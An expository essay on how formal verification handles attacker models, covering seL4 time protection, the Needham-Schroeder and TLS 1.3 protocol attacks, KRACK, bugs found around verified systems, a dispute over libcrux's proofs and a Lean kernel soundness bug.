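The kernel also depends on the hardware. The Arm and Intel-compatible processors that the original researchers tested had internal state that no instruction could reset. Other researchers have since added an instruction called `fence.t` to an open-source RISC-V processor. The instruction resets everything in the core and waits for a set time. Adding it increased the chip's area by 0.4%.

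Proving time protection is difficult because nobody outside the manufacturer knows exactly how a processor will access memory. It may reorder instructions, and its rules for replacing cached data are usually secret. Buckley and colleagues avoid predicting the exact sequence. For each domain $d$, they calculate a set $T_d$ of all the addresses that might be touched while $d$ runs, including by the kernel. They then require

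$$T_d \subseteq M_d ,$$

where $M_d$ is the memory assigned to $d$. Any sequence of accesses within this set affects only $d$'s part of the divided caches, and the kernel resets the rest before the next domain runs. It therefore doesn't matter if $T_d$ includes some addresses that the processor never uses.

In 2023 they proved that a system has time protection if it meets this condition and the hardware meets certain requirements. They hadn't yet proved that seL4 meets the condition. They first tried making seL4's specification record each address the kernel touched. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, reports that this broke more than 685 existing proofs, not counting those the team had already repaired. Many proofs relied on certain operations changing nothing, but those operations now changed the record.

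The team now fixes the set of permitted addresses in advance and proves that the kernel's references never point outside it. The proof for seL4's abstract specification was still in progress in September 2026. Liang's *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* showed how to extend the result to the C code, but only for a small part of the kernel. The planned theorem covers one processor core and domains that don't communicate.

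Communication creates another timing channel. Suppose a policy lets a camera send data to a recorder but not receive data from it. If they share memory, the recorder can affect what stays in the cache by reading the data, and the camera can detect the difference. Copying the data to separate memory closes this channel but adds about 19–34% overhead per page. The team is now working with a RISC-V chip whose outer cache has adjustable partitions that the kernel can reset separately.

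The difficulty of verification has changed what the team asks of hardware manufacturers. Software can try to reset a cache by loading other data into it, but the team couldn't verify that this works without knowing the cache's replacement policy. Sison, in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, argues that it would be rather intrusive to ask manufacturers for such details. It is easier to ask for an instruction that resets the cache, because its specification can leave the rest of the design secret.

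### Studying attackers or studying processors?

The constant-time policy was a response to researchers breaking cryptographic libraries by timing them, but the entries on its list came from facts about processors, such as how an address affects a cache. Similarly, Spectre led researchers to include mispredicted instructions in the speculative contract, but to do this they needed to know how processors handle branches, not who would carry out the attack or why.

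Revizor found Spectre by comparing measurements from automatically generated programs, which is some evidence that automated testing could discover such leaks without anyone having to think about attackers. However, its designers already knew about Spectre and built the tool to look for leaks of that kind. A tool that measured only the cache could also miss a leak through another part of the chip.

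The prefetcher is a better test because Vicarte and colleagues warned of the danger from an academic design, before anyone had found such a prefetcher in a commercial chip. Apple's engineers presumably knew how their own prefetcher worked, while outsiders had to reverse-engineer it. The GoFetch team still needed ingenuity to find inputs that turned a guess about a key into something that looked like an address. That required knowing what an attacker can send and measure, but not what the attacker wants.

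Time protection depended least on particular attacks, because its designers started from the principle that the kernel must divide or reset all shared hardware state, whether or not anyone has found a way to exploit it. They still had to decide which attackers to exclude, and left out those who measure the chip's temperature or power consumption.

UW PLSE's *When is a Verified Program Secure?* argues that security is a property of people and their needs, not of programs. This is right about what to protect and from whom, but it fits the hardware side of a leakage contract poorly. Whether division by zero is faster than division by 42 doesn't depend on anyone's needs. People's needs matter when someone decides which data is secret. SecDMP, for example, protects only the memory that software has marked, and no one can work out which values to mark from the chip's design.

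## Is it enough to assume the strongest possible attacker?

The proofs about seL4 cover every program that a hostile user could run, so they don't depend on guessing which one an attacker would choose. Designers of cryptographic protocols do something similar with networks. A protocol is an agreed sequence of messages by which computers achieve some goal, such as confirming each other's identity. The designers assume the attacker can do anything the network permits, then try to prove that the protocol still achieves its goal.

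Overestimating the attacker is safe in one respect. If a strong attacker can do everything a weak one can, every run that is possible with the weak attacker is also possible with the strong one. So if the strong attacker never learns the key, the weak one doesn't either. This argument covers real attackers only if the model includes everything they can do.

### An attacker who controls the network

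In *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (1978), Needham and Schroeder assumed that an intruder could put a computer on every communication path and so copy, alter, replay or invent messages. They conceded that this might seem "an extreme view" but called it "the only safe one". They also assumed that the intruder couldn't readily find encryption keys, and that each participant had a secure place to compute.

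Dolev and Yao (1983) turned similar assumptions into a mathematical model in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*. In public-key encryption, each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which only they can use to decrypt it. Researchers still call an attacker who controls the network but can't break encryption a Dolev-Yao attacker.

Five rules define what such an attacker can work out. Let $B$ be the set of messages the attacker has seen, and let $B \vdash m$ mean that the attacker can produce message $m$ from them. Write $m.m'$ for two messages joined together, $\{m\}_k$ for $m$ encrypted with key $k$, and $k^{-1}$ for the key that decrypts it. The rules, as given by Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, are:

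1. Repeat a message: $m \in B \Rightarrow B \vdash m$.
2. Join two messages: $B \vdash m \wedge B \vdash m' \Rightarrow B \vdash m.m'$.
3. Split a joined message: $B \vdash m.m' \Rightarrow B \vdash m \wedge B \vdash m'$.
4. Encrypt with a known key: $B \vdash m \wedge B \vdash k \Rightarrow B \vdash \{m\}_k$.
5. Decrypt with the matching key: $B \vdash \{m\}_k \wedge B \vdash k^{-1} \Rightarrow B \vdash m$.

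The model has no rule for guessing a key or learning part of an encrypted message, so it treats encryption as perfect. Because of this, Backes and Schunter (2006), in *From Absence of Certain Vulnerabilities towards Security Proofs*, doubted that a proof in the model could rule out all attacks, though they accepted that the model was good for finding flaws.

Even with perfect encryption, a protocol is easy to get wrong. In one of Dolev and Yao's examples, Alice sends Bob a secret encrypted with his public key, and Bob replies with the same secret encrypted with hers. An attacker, Charlie, can copy Alice's message and send it to Bob under his own name. Bob follows the protocol and returns the secret encrypted with Charlie's key.

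Putting the sender's name inside the encryption makes the protocol secure, because Bob then notices the mismatch. But it becomes insecure again if the participants also encrypt the secret a second time, inside the first layer. Charlie can take Bob's encrypted reply to Alice, wrap it in a new outer layer with his own name, and send it to her as the start of a new conversation. She removes a layer of Bob's encryption to answer. After two such conversations, Charlie has the secret.

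### Six messages that fool Bob

Needham and Schroeder's public-key protocol lets two people confirm each other's identity. It has seven messages, but four of them only fetch public keys. The other three use nonces, which are random numbers that someone generates for a single run. If Alice ($A$) starts a session with Bob ($B$), the messages are:

$$\begin{aligned}
A \to B &: \{N_A, A\}_{K_B} \\
B \to A &: \{N_A, N_B\}_{K_A} \\
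A \to B &: \{N_B\}_{K_B}
\end{aligned}$$

Only Bob can decrypt the first message, so when Alice gets her nonce $N_A$ back, she concludes that Bob is there. Only Alice can decrypt the second, so when Bob gets $N_B$ back, he concludes that he is talking to Alice.

*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) shows that Bob's conclusion can be false. The attack starts when Alice opens an ordinary session with Charlie, another user of the network.

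1. Alice sends Charlie $\{N_A, A\}_{K_C}$, as the protocol requires.
2. Charlie decrypts this, encrypts the contents with Bob's public key, and sends Bob $\{N_A, A\}_{K_B}$ while pretending to be Alice.
3. Bob replies to Alice with $\{N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$. Charlie intercepts the reply but can't read it.
4. Charlie forwards it to Alice unchanged, as though it were his own reply to her first message.
5. Alice finds the nonce she expected, so she finishes her session with Charlie by sending him $\{N_B\}_{K_C}$.
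6. Charlie decrypts $N_B$ and sends Bob $\{N_B\}_{K_B}$.

Bob now believes he has completed a session with Alice, who has never tried to contact him. People had suggested using the two nonces as shared secrets to authenticate later messages. If Bob is a bank, Charlie can therefore include the nonces in a request to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to his own.

To fix the protocol, Bob only needs to include his name in the second message, making it $\{N_A, N_B, B\}_{K_A}$. Charlie can still forward this to Alice, but she will reject it because she expects to see Charlie's name.

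Lowe's later paper showed that a computer could find the attack. The tool FDR compares a model of a system with a specification by exploring the model's possible executions. The specification required that Bob complete a session with Alice only if she had started one with him. FDR returned the sequence above as a counterexample. It found no attack on the corrected protocol in a system with one initiator and one responder, each limited to one run. Lowe then proved by hand that an attack on any larger system would imply an attack on this small one.

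### The dishonest insider

Lowe's attack follows all five rules, and Charlie needs no more power over the network than Needham and Schroeder allowed in 1978. But he also has his own key, and Alice is willing to talk to him.

Needham and Schroeder hadn't considered a dishonest participant. In *Keynote Address* (2000), Needham recalled assuming that the participants were "honest people" or "correct programs", while the environment was "thoroughly wicked". Anderson and Bond make a similar point about a different flaw in the 1978 paper, noting that Needham and Schroeder claimed only to protect honest insiders from dishonest outsiders. In *The Descent of BAN*, Paulson therefore treats Lowe's attack as a classic case of disagreement about working assumptions.

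In *Modeling and Analyzing Security in the Presence of Compromising Adversaries*, Basin and Cremers (2010) used an automated tool to test protocols against ten kinds of attacker. The tool found no attack on the original Needham-Schroeder protocol by an outsider who controlled the network, but it found one when the attacker could also use the keys of someone other than Alice and Bob. It found no attack on Lowe's corrected protocol in either case.

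In 1983, twelve years before Lowe published the attack, Dolev and Yao described their attacker as a legitimate user of the network. A strong enough attacker model was therefore available, but it didn't help until someone applied it to this protocol and searched thoroughly for attacks.

The original assumption was that people who hold keys are honest. Dropping it doesn't require any knowledge of people. A prover with no information about minds could plausibly derive that anyone with a key can start a session, and it would have no basis for assuming that those people are honest.

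### Stolen keys and readable memory

In the traditional model, a participant is either honest throughout or entirely under the attacker's control. But real break-ins are often partial. A thief might steal a laptop after a conversation has ended, or malicious software might read a computer's main memory but not the protected chip that holds its permanent keys.

Basin and Cremers described such cases systematically. Their rules for compromise specify what the attacker obtains, whose it is, and when the theft happens. For example, one rule applies only when the session under study has finished. If $K$ is everything the attacker knows and $a$ is any participant, the attacker may then take

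$$K \;\longrightarrow\; K \cup \text{LongTermKeys}(a) .$$

Any combination of these seven rules defines an attacker. Several established security guarantees consist of a simple requirement paired with a particular kind of theft.

| Guarantee | Requirement | What the attacker may steal |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect forward secrecy | the session's key stays secret | anyone's permanent keys, after the session |
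| Known-key security | the session's key stays secret | the keys of unrelated sessions |
| Resistance to key-compromise impersonation | the other party is who they claim to be | the permanent keys of the person being deceived |

The corrected Needham-Schroeder protocol fails against seven of the ten attackers that Basin and Cremers tried. For instance, someone who records a session and later steals the participants' private keys can decrypt both nonces. Lowe had conjectured only that the protocol was safe against attacks that didn't exploit the encryption method, and hadn't considered stolen keys.

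The tool also found a new attack on HMQV, a protocol that already had a security proof. The proof assumed that an attacker could read certain temporary secrets, but not the result of an intermediate calculation that combines Bob's temporary secret with his permanent one. An attacker who reads that result from memory can reuse it later to impersonate Bob to Alice, without learning his permanent key. The proof's value therefore depends on where an engineer puts this calculation. The attack fails if Bob performs the whole protocol inside a tamper-proof chip. If he performs all of it in ordinary memory, an attacker who can read that memory gets his permanent key as well.

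### Two analyses of TLS 1.3

The TLS protocol protects most web traffic. Its maintainers usually fixed earlier versions after researchers announced attacks, but they invited academics to analyse drafts of version 1.3 before its release.

Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, modelled the tenth draft in Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of protocols with any number of simultaneous sessions. They proved that the draft met its main goals, although the proof took a good deal of manual guidance. They then added a proposed feature that let a server ask for a client's identity after the connection had started, and found an attack.

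1. Alice connects to Charlie, and Charlie separately connects to Bob's server. Each pair agrees on its own secret for resuming the connection later.
2. When Alice resumes her connection, Charlie also resumes his with Bob. He passes Alice's nonce to Bob and Bob's nonce to Alice, so the two sets of opening messages match, except for the "Finished" messages, which depend on the secrets.
3. Charlie asks Bob for something that requires proof of identity. Bob requests a signature, and Charlie passes the request on to Alice.
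4. Alice signs a summary of the opening messages that leaves out the Finished messages. Her signature therefore fits both connections, and when Charlie forwards it, Bob accepts him as Alice.

As in Lowe's attack, Alice willingly talks to Charlie, and he uses her honest answer to deceive Bob. The eleventh draft had the client sign the Finished message as well, which appears to prevent the attack. Someone had already proposed this change, but the working group hadn't realised that security depended on it.

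A year later, *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3*, by Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, analysed draft 21. The draft listed eight properties for the handshake, and the researchers modelled six, leaving out protection against downgrades to older versions or weaker encryption, and privacy for the participants' identities. The TLS documents described a Dolev-Yao attacker, but two of the six properties were perfect forward secrecy and resistance to key-compromise impersonation, which only make sense if the attacker can also steal long-term keys. The researchers used a stronger attacker and proved most of the required properties.

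They also found that the client and server can disagree about whether the client has proved its identity. The server may reject the client's certificate without telling the client, so the client can't always know whether the server has accepted it. This can happen without an attacker, and an application that assumes both sides agree could go wrong.

The researchers published a copy of the TLS specification annotated to show which parts they had modelled and how. This is useful because even a strong attacker in a model can't exploit a step that the model leaves out. Proofs about Wi-Fi before the KRACK attack left out such a step.

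### From the protocol to the program

A secure protocol doesn't guarantee a secure program. Programmers can forget a check or accidentally write a key to a log file. Verifying a large program line by line to rule this out would take too long, so *The Secrets Must Not Flow* presents Diodon, a method that concentrates verification on the code that implements the protocol.

The researchers first use Tamarin to prove the protocol secure against a Dolev-Yao attacker. They then prove that the code implementing it, the "core", sends and receives only what the protocol allows. Automatic tools check that nothing the rest of the program sends or prints depends on the protocol's secrets. In a small example, the tools would report an error if a programmer added a line that printed a data structure containing the key. The tools also check that the rest of the program calls the core correctly and doesn't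 interfere with the core's data.

The strength of the attacker makes this division possible. A Dolev-Yao attacker can send any message that doesn't require a secret. If the rest of the program uses no secrets in its communications, every message it sends is one the attacker could have sent, so the proof about the protocol already covers it.

The researchers applied Diodon to an Amazon Web Services program with over 100,000 lines of code, part of which sets up encrypted sessions for controlling remote computers. They had to verify only about 1% of the code in detail, which took less than three person-months. They proved that the session keys stay secret and that the two sides agree on them. The proof still assumes, among other things, that the program has no undefined behaviour and no data races, which occur when two parts of a program access the same memory at once without coordination.

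### Attackers whom no protocol can resist

So far, making the attacker stronger has made the theorems more useful. But some guarantees become impossible if the attacker is strong enough.

Suppose a car maker wants to prove that every car eventually receives its security updates. A Dolev-Yao attacker can discard every message, so no protocol can guarantee this. A timer can guarantee that an update attempt ends within an hour, but not that the update arrives.

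In *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates*, Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues (2025) analysed an update system whose designers wanted the process to end eventually, in success or an error. Their attacker can intercept, insert and modify messages, but can delay delivery only for a limited time, and the channels are otherwise reliable. These assumptions exclude an attacker who jams a car's connection indefinitely. They proved their confidentiality and authenticity results mechanically, but even with these assumptions, they argued only from the design that the process would end.

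Basin points out that a promise of an eventual response is not much use in security. A server that answers after ten years satisfies it. Users usually need an answer within a fixed time, so the model has to limit how long the attacker can delay messages.

Unlimited physical access causes a similar problem. Suppose Charlie can copy everything in Alice's computer, including her keys and whatever she has typed. He can then send exactly the messages that her computer would send. Bob sees only messages, so no protocol can help him tell Charlie from Alice.

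Basin and Cremers had to restrict their attackers. Their rules don't let the attacker steal the key of the session under study, because the attacker would then win trivially. The attacker can steal the participants' random numbers from that session but not their other temporary data, because it was unclear whether any protocol could remain secure if that data were stolen.

Assuming too strong an attacker can also hide the benefits of a good defence. A tamper-proof chip for permanent keys is unnecessary if nobody can read the computer's memory, and useless if the attacker can read the chip as well. Its benefit appears only when the assumed attacker can read the memory but not the chip.

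### Deciding which attackers to leave out

Somebody has to decide how strong an attacker to assume. For protocols with many participants, designers often assume that only a limited share of them misbehave, and security certifiers grade attackers by the time, skill and equipment they need. HACMS left out physical attacks partly because of their cost.

Suppose extracting the key from a travel card takes a laboratory and \$50,000. If each card has its own key and holds at most \$100, a thief loses money on every card. But if a million cards share one key, a single extraction could give access to as much as \$100 million. The attack on the chip is the same in both cases, so its cost alone doesn't determine whether the designers can ignore it.

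Estimating that it costs \$50,000 to extract a card's key takes physical knowledge, while predicting that nobody will spend that much to steal \$100 takes knowledge of incentives. That prediction could be wrong, because someone might want to embarrass the transport company or find out where a particular passenger has been. If the company gives each card its own key, it can rely less on such predictions, because extracting one key does little damage whatever the motive.

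### Should designers think like attackers?

Security experts disagree about how designers should find the threats that belong in a model. In a 2008 essay, *The Security Mindset*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued for learning to think like an attacker. One of his examples is a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering live ants by post. Schneier noticed that anyone could use the card to have live ants sent to someone else. In his view, engineers normally think about how to make things work, but security requires thinking about how to make them fail, a habit he considers harder to teach than technical knowledge.

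Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, considers "think like an attacker" poor advice for most engineers. He compares it to telling someone who has never worked in a restaurant kitchen to think like a professional chef. Engineers who try to imagine attackers may also dismiss a real weakness because they can't see why anyone would exploit it.

Shostack's *Threat Modeling* (2014) recommends starting from the system. Designers draw a diagram of its parts, the data that passes between them, and the boundaries where one part shouldn't trust another without checking. They then go through a list of things that could go wrong at each point. The best-known list, STRIDE, covers pretending to be someone else, tampering with data, denying one's own actions, disclosing information, blocking a service, and gaining powers one shouldn't have. A designer who applied the first item to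 the ant company's order card would ask whether the person who filled it in lives at that address.

The history of protocols mostly supports Shostack. A designer following the list in 1978 would have asked whether anyone could pretend to be Alice. The designer wouldn't have found Lowe's six-message attack from the list, but experts who studied the protocol also missed it for 17 years. A program later found it by searching through the attacker's permitted actions.

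Schneier's approach is more useful when the diagram is incomplete. Before Spectre, a designer could easily have left out the processor's cache. The missing knowledge was about processors, not criminals, although Basin says that attackers' capabilities are notoriously hard to model because people are so creative. A prover with no model of minds could plausibly follow Shostack's method and, given enough information about physics, add some of the missing parts to the diagram. Deciding which of the resulting threats were worth paying to prevent would be much harder for it.

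## What knowledge was missing when attacks got past verified systems?

Verified systems that failed anyway give some evidence about what a threat model needs. For each one, we can ask whether knowing more about the interface, the hardware or people would have prevented the failure.

### Memory that changes without a write

A formal model usually treats memory as a function $m$ from addresses to values. Reading changes nothing, and writing $v$ to address $a$ produces a new memory $m'$ in which

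$$m'(a) = v \quad\text{and}\quad m'(b) = m(b) \text{ for every } b \neq a .$$

In the model, only a write to a cell can change it, so nobody has to state this as an assumption. Murray and van Oorschot point out that Rowhammer violates the assumption, since frequent reads of one row of cells can flip bits in a neighbouring row. If $b$ holds part of the table that controls which memory each program may use, a flipped bit there could give the attacker access to the kernel's memory.

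The interface permits all of these reads, so the missing knowledge was physical. Memory cells hold small electric charges, and frequent activity in one row can disturb the charges in the next. Someone who knew this could, without knowing the attacker's motives, add a rule to the model that lets cells near a heavily used row change arbitrarily. Many isolation proofs would then fail until the designers added a defence, such as leaving unused rows between different programs' memory.

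Spectre also exposed missing knowledge about the physical hardware, and Murray and van Oorschot warn that processors may have other exotic features that nobody has yet modeled.

### A Wi-Fi key installed twice

The WPA2 protocol protects most Wi-Fi networks. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point (usually a router) to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005, researchers published a proof that this "four-way handshake" keeps the key secret even if an attacker tampers with or replays messages. Other researchers proved that the encryption is secure as long as the laptop never uses the same nonce twice with one key. The nonce here is a packet counter that starts at zero and goes up with each packet.

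*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) noted that the handshake had gone more than a decade without an attack, apart from password guessing. Vanhoef and Frank Piessens had just found one, which they called KRACK.

1. The laptop and the access point exchange random numbers in the first two messages. Each combines these with a secret they already share to calculate the key.
2. The access point sends message 3. The laptop installs the key, sets its packet counter to zero and replies with message 4.
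3. The attacker, who is relaying messages between the two, blocks message 4. The laptop starts sending encrypted packets.
4. The access point has received no reply, so it sends message 3 again, and the attacker lets it through.
5. The laptop installs the same key again and resets the counter. Its next packets reuse nonces that it has already used.

To encrypt packet $m$, the laptop combines it by XOR with a string $F(K,n)$ calculated from the key $K$ and the nonce $n$. If it later encrypts $m'$ with the same key and nonce, the attacker sees

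$$c = m \oplus F(K,n) \quad\text{and}\quad c' = m' \oplus F(K,n), \quad\text{so}\quad c \oplus c' = m \oplus m' .$$

An attacker who can guess $m$, perhaps because it is a standard request, can then calculate $m'$ without ever learning the key.

Both theorems are still true. The first is that $K$ stays secret, and the second applies only if no nonce repeats. Nobody had proved that the handshake prevents nonces from repeating. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) attributes the failure largely to this gap between the two proofs. It also criticises the Wi-Fi standard, which was hard for outside researchers to obtain and had no formal description of the handshake's states, so programmers had to work from scattered pieces of pseudocode.

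The missing knowledge was that the interface allows message 3 to arrive twice and resets the counter when a key is installed. Discovering this didn't require imagining an attacker. Vanhoef was rereading Wi-Fi code from the OpenBSD operating system, noticed the function that installs the key, and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. The same fault can occur by accident if radio noise destroys message 4.

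The result was worse on some Android and Linux devices, whose software erased its copy of the key after installing it, apparently because of a remark in the standard. When message 3 arrived again, the software installed the erased copy, and the device then encrypted its traffic with a key made entirely of zeros. Erasing a key is normally good practice, but here it made the attack much easier.

In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens published ways around the first repairs. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built the first formal model detailed enough to show the attacks. They used Tamarin, which normally treats encryption as perfect and so makes reusing a nonce harmless. They added rules that let the attacker exploit a repeated nonce, and included easily overlooked features such as resent messages and a power-saving mode. Their model showed the attacks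 on the unrepaired protocol, and they proved that certain repairs keep the keys secret. The work took about 12 person-months, and much of the difficulty was in understanding a standard of more than 3,000 pages.

Cryptographers already knew that repeated nonces were dangerous, and the standard's designers knew that the access point could resend messages. A prover with no information about people could plausibly have combined these facts if someone had given it the whole protocol.

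### Sixteen bugs around three verified systems

A distributed system often keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives if one crashes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They spent more than eight months reading and testing the code, and found 16 bugs.

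None of the bugs were in the protocols that keep the copies consistent. This is impressive, because such protocols are notoriously hard to implement and the researchers specifically looked for mistakes in them. They also found many protocol errors when they reviewed known bugs in mature unverified systems.

Eleven of the bugs were in or around the "shim layer", the code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Verdi was written as if one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, so the server crashed when a call returned only part of it. Verdi also deleted its old saved state before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps could lose data.

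Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated through UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. The researchers constructed a test in which this broke the guarantee that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause:

1. Client A stores "NA" under a key, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another key.
3. The network delivers a second copy of A's first update, which replaces "Request" with "NA" on one of the servers.
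4. Client C, using that server, reads "Reply" but finds "NA" where the request should be.

One bug looked more like a conventional attack. Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks but didn't check whether a client's input contained them. A client could ask for a key containing a line break and a second command, and the server would carry out both commands. After that, a client who asked for one value received the reply to a different request.

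The most awkward bug for a verifier was in a function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. The function listed the updates that a recovering server had missed. If there were more than 500,000, it used up the memory available for nested calls and crashed the server. The proof didn't account for this limit, just as the ARM proof didn't account for time.

Someone who knew exactly what the operating system and network permit could easily have avoided most of these bugs, but that knowledge wasn't always easy to get. The researchers found that many basic functions in OCaml, the language of the shim code in Verdi and Chapar, had three sentences of documentation or fewer. Avoiding the bugs didn't require knowledge of attackers, since lost packets, crashes and slow servers triggered most of them. The researchers built testing tools that detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

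Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these bugs could make the tools accept incorrect programs. The last two bugs were in specifications. One was a check in a Chapar client that could never fail. If a post said "Uploaded", the program checked that the post wasn't empty, when it should have checked that the photo was there.

The other specification bug, in IronFleet, was a disagreement about what users want. If a client asks a server to add 10 to an account, the reply gets lost, and the client asks again, most users would want the server to recognise the repeated request and add 10 only once. IronFleet's server did this, but its specification didn't require it. The researchers switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the proof still succeeded.

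IronFleet's developers said they already knew about this, and that they didn't take the guarantee they had proved to include executing each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues counted it as a bug because applications generally expect such a guarantee. Whether it is a bug depends on what the library's users expect, so studying the network can't settle the question. The case is a small example of missing incentive knowledge, or at least of a failure to agree on it.

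The researchers recommend breaking the program on purpose and checking whether the proof fails, which would reveal gaps like this one. A prover that knew nothing about minds could run this test and discover that IronFleet's proof still succeeds when the program stops ignoring repeated requests, but it couldn't tell from the result whether anyone would mind the change.

The researchers acknowledge that three prototypes are a small sample. They also focused on the systems' own code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs in other things the proofs rely on.

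### A tiny file that asks for exabytes

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof checker. In 2026, ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean implementation of the widely used compression library zlib. If $C$ compresses data and $D$ decompresses it, one of the main theorems is that for all data $x$ smaller than a gigabyte,

$$D(C(x)) = x .$$

This theorem alone gives little protection against an attacker, because it covers only files that $C$ produced, and an attacker can give $D$ any file. However, Lean's rules prevent many memory errors in programs written in it.

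*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip with an AI agent, Claude. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation because the agent might give up if it knew the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 executions, and tried 48 handmade files based on known weaknesses in zlib. It found no memory errors in the verified code.

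It did find two bugs elsewhere. The first was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had verified. An archive's header lists the size of the compressed data, and lean-zip tried to set aside that much memory without checking whether the file was that large. A 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes could crash the program. `unzip` checks the listed size against the actual file first.

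The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on while it runs. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime asks for $24 + n$ bytes of memory, because it needs 24 for its own records. Numbers in this code have 64 bits and return to zero after $2^{64} - 1$, so for the largest possible $n$ the calculation gives

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}} .$$

The runtime therefore set aside 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. Anything that didn't fit would overwrite other parts of memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released up to that point.

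Knowing what an attacker could do would have been enough to prevent both bugs. The ZIP format lets an attacker put any 64-bit number in the header, and the rules of 64-bit arithmetic determine what happens next, whatever the attacker's reason for choosing that number.

The experiment is good evidence that verification eliminated memory errors from lean-zip's core. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of failure, because the fuzzers tested mainly for crashes and misuse of memory and wouldn't have detected a secret leaking through the program's timing.

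### Who checked libcrux's proofs?

Cryspen develops verified cryptographic software, including the library libcrux. In February 2026, the auditing firm Symbolic Software published several vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. By June, the firm's Nadim Kobeissi had brought the total to thirteen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), which calls the company CE Labs, reports that nine were in unverified code and four were in specifications and proofs that Cryspen presented as verified.

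Some of the nine mistakes were serious. hpke-rs numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter, which returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and made the library reuse nonces, the same danger as in KRACK. Another bug put bytes in the wrong order on some platforms and caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Better knowledge of interfaces would have prevented most of the nine.

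A week after the first report, Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, replied with *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), in which he argued that bugs in verified libraries usually turn up in the unverified code around the edges. Cryspen's staff had seen this with HACL\*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. Over nine years, most of the bugs its users found were in 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code, although its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. Bhargavan admitted introducing one of libcrux's recent bugs, in a platform-specific operation's fallback code, which never ran on the machines used for testing. He also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

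Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* responded with three. The simplest concerns ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on keys that should resist quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers from 0 to 3328 into $d$ bits. To recover an approximate value from a compressed number $x$, a program multiplies it by 3329, divides by $2^d$ and rounds to the nearest whole number. It can do the rounding by adding half the divisor and then discarding the remainder:

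$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329x + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor .$$

The specification added 1664 instead of $2^{d-1}$. Someone seems to have copied 1664 from compression, where it is the right number because the divisor is 3329. If $d = 1$ and $x = 0$, the answer should be 0, but the specification gives 832. Symbolic Software claims that the specification is wrong for every input at all five sizes it lists. This is slightly exaggerated, because both formulas give 0 for $d = 11$ and $x = 0$.

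The program used the correct formula, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed. But Cryspen's build system accepted the relevant part without checking it. Another specification left out a step in encryption and added two polynomials written in incompatible forms, though the program was again correct.

The third mistake was in a proof containing the claim that a function whose results range from 0 to 4095 only produces values that fit in a single bit. The build system skipped slow proofs by default, including this one, and Symbolic Software found no automatic process in the project that turned them on. Yet Cryspen's documentation listed the module as fully verified. Bhargavan had replied that Cryspen reverifies all the code before accepting any change. His reply is compatible with Symbolic Software's finding only if "reverifies" leaves out the proofs that the build system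 skips.

Symbolic Software sells audits and Cryspen sells verified software, so both have a commercial interest. The published code supports Symbolic Software on the main point, that the documentation claimed more than anyone had checked. But an attacker would have gained nothing from the two wrong specifications, because the programs people ran were correct in those places. Since nobody had checked the proofs, it seems more accurate to say that Cryspen mislabelled some unverified code than that verification failed.

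None of the three kinds of knowledge was missing here. The ML-KEM standard gives the correct formula, and anyone could have tested the specification with zero as the input. A prover with no knowledge of people could easily have run the skipped proofs, which would probably have exposed the errors.

In a follow-up, *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi wrote five pieces of insecure code that compile, pass their tests, and go through Cryspen's translation tool without a warning. The attacker here would be a programmer who writes code to get past the verifier. People have mostly used verification tools to find their own mistakes, so the tools' designers had less reason to consider such an attacker.

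### A proof that 0 = 1

Proof checkers face the same problem. On 25 July 2026, a public repository appeared with a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture, a famous open problem, is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when even, or triple it and add one when odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel, which checks every step of a proof, accepted the disproof and reported no extra assumptions. Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it too.

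The disproof was a forgery. Three days later, another researcher traced it to a bug in Lean's kernel, and a fix was available the next day. Brossard (2026) explains the bug in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* and uses it to make Lean accept that 0 = 1.

Lean gives every value a type, which determines what one can do with it. Suppose $C$ and $W$ are record types with different fields. An expression that takes the first field of a $C$ should apply only to a $C$, but in certain nested definitions the kernel didn't check this and accepted a $W$ instead. The attacker also had to find two expressions with the same hash, a short number that the kernel uses when comparing expressions. Together, these tricks made the kernel treat a value of one type as a value of another. This was enough to derive a contradiction, from which one can prove any theorem, even that an insecure program is secure.

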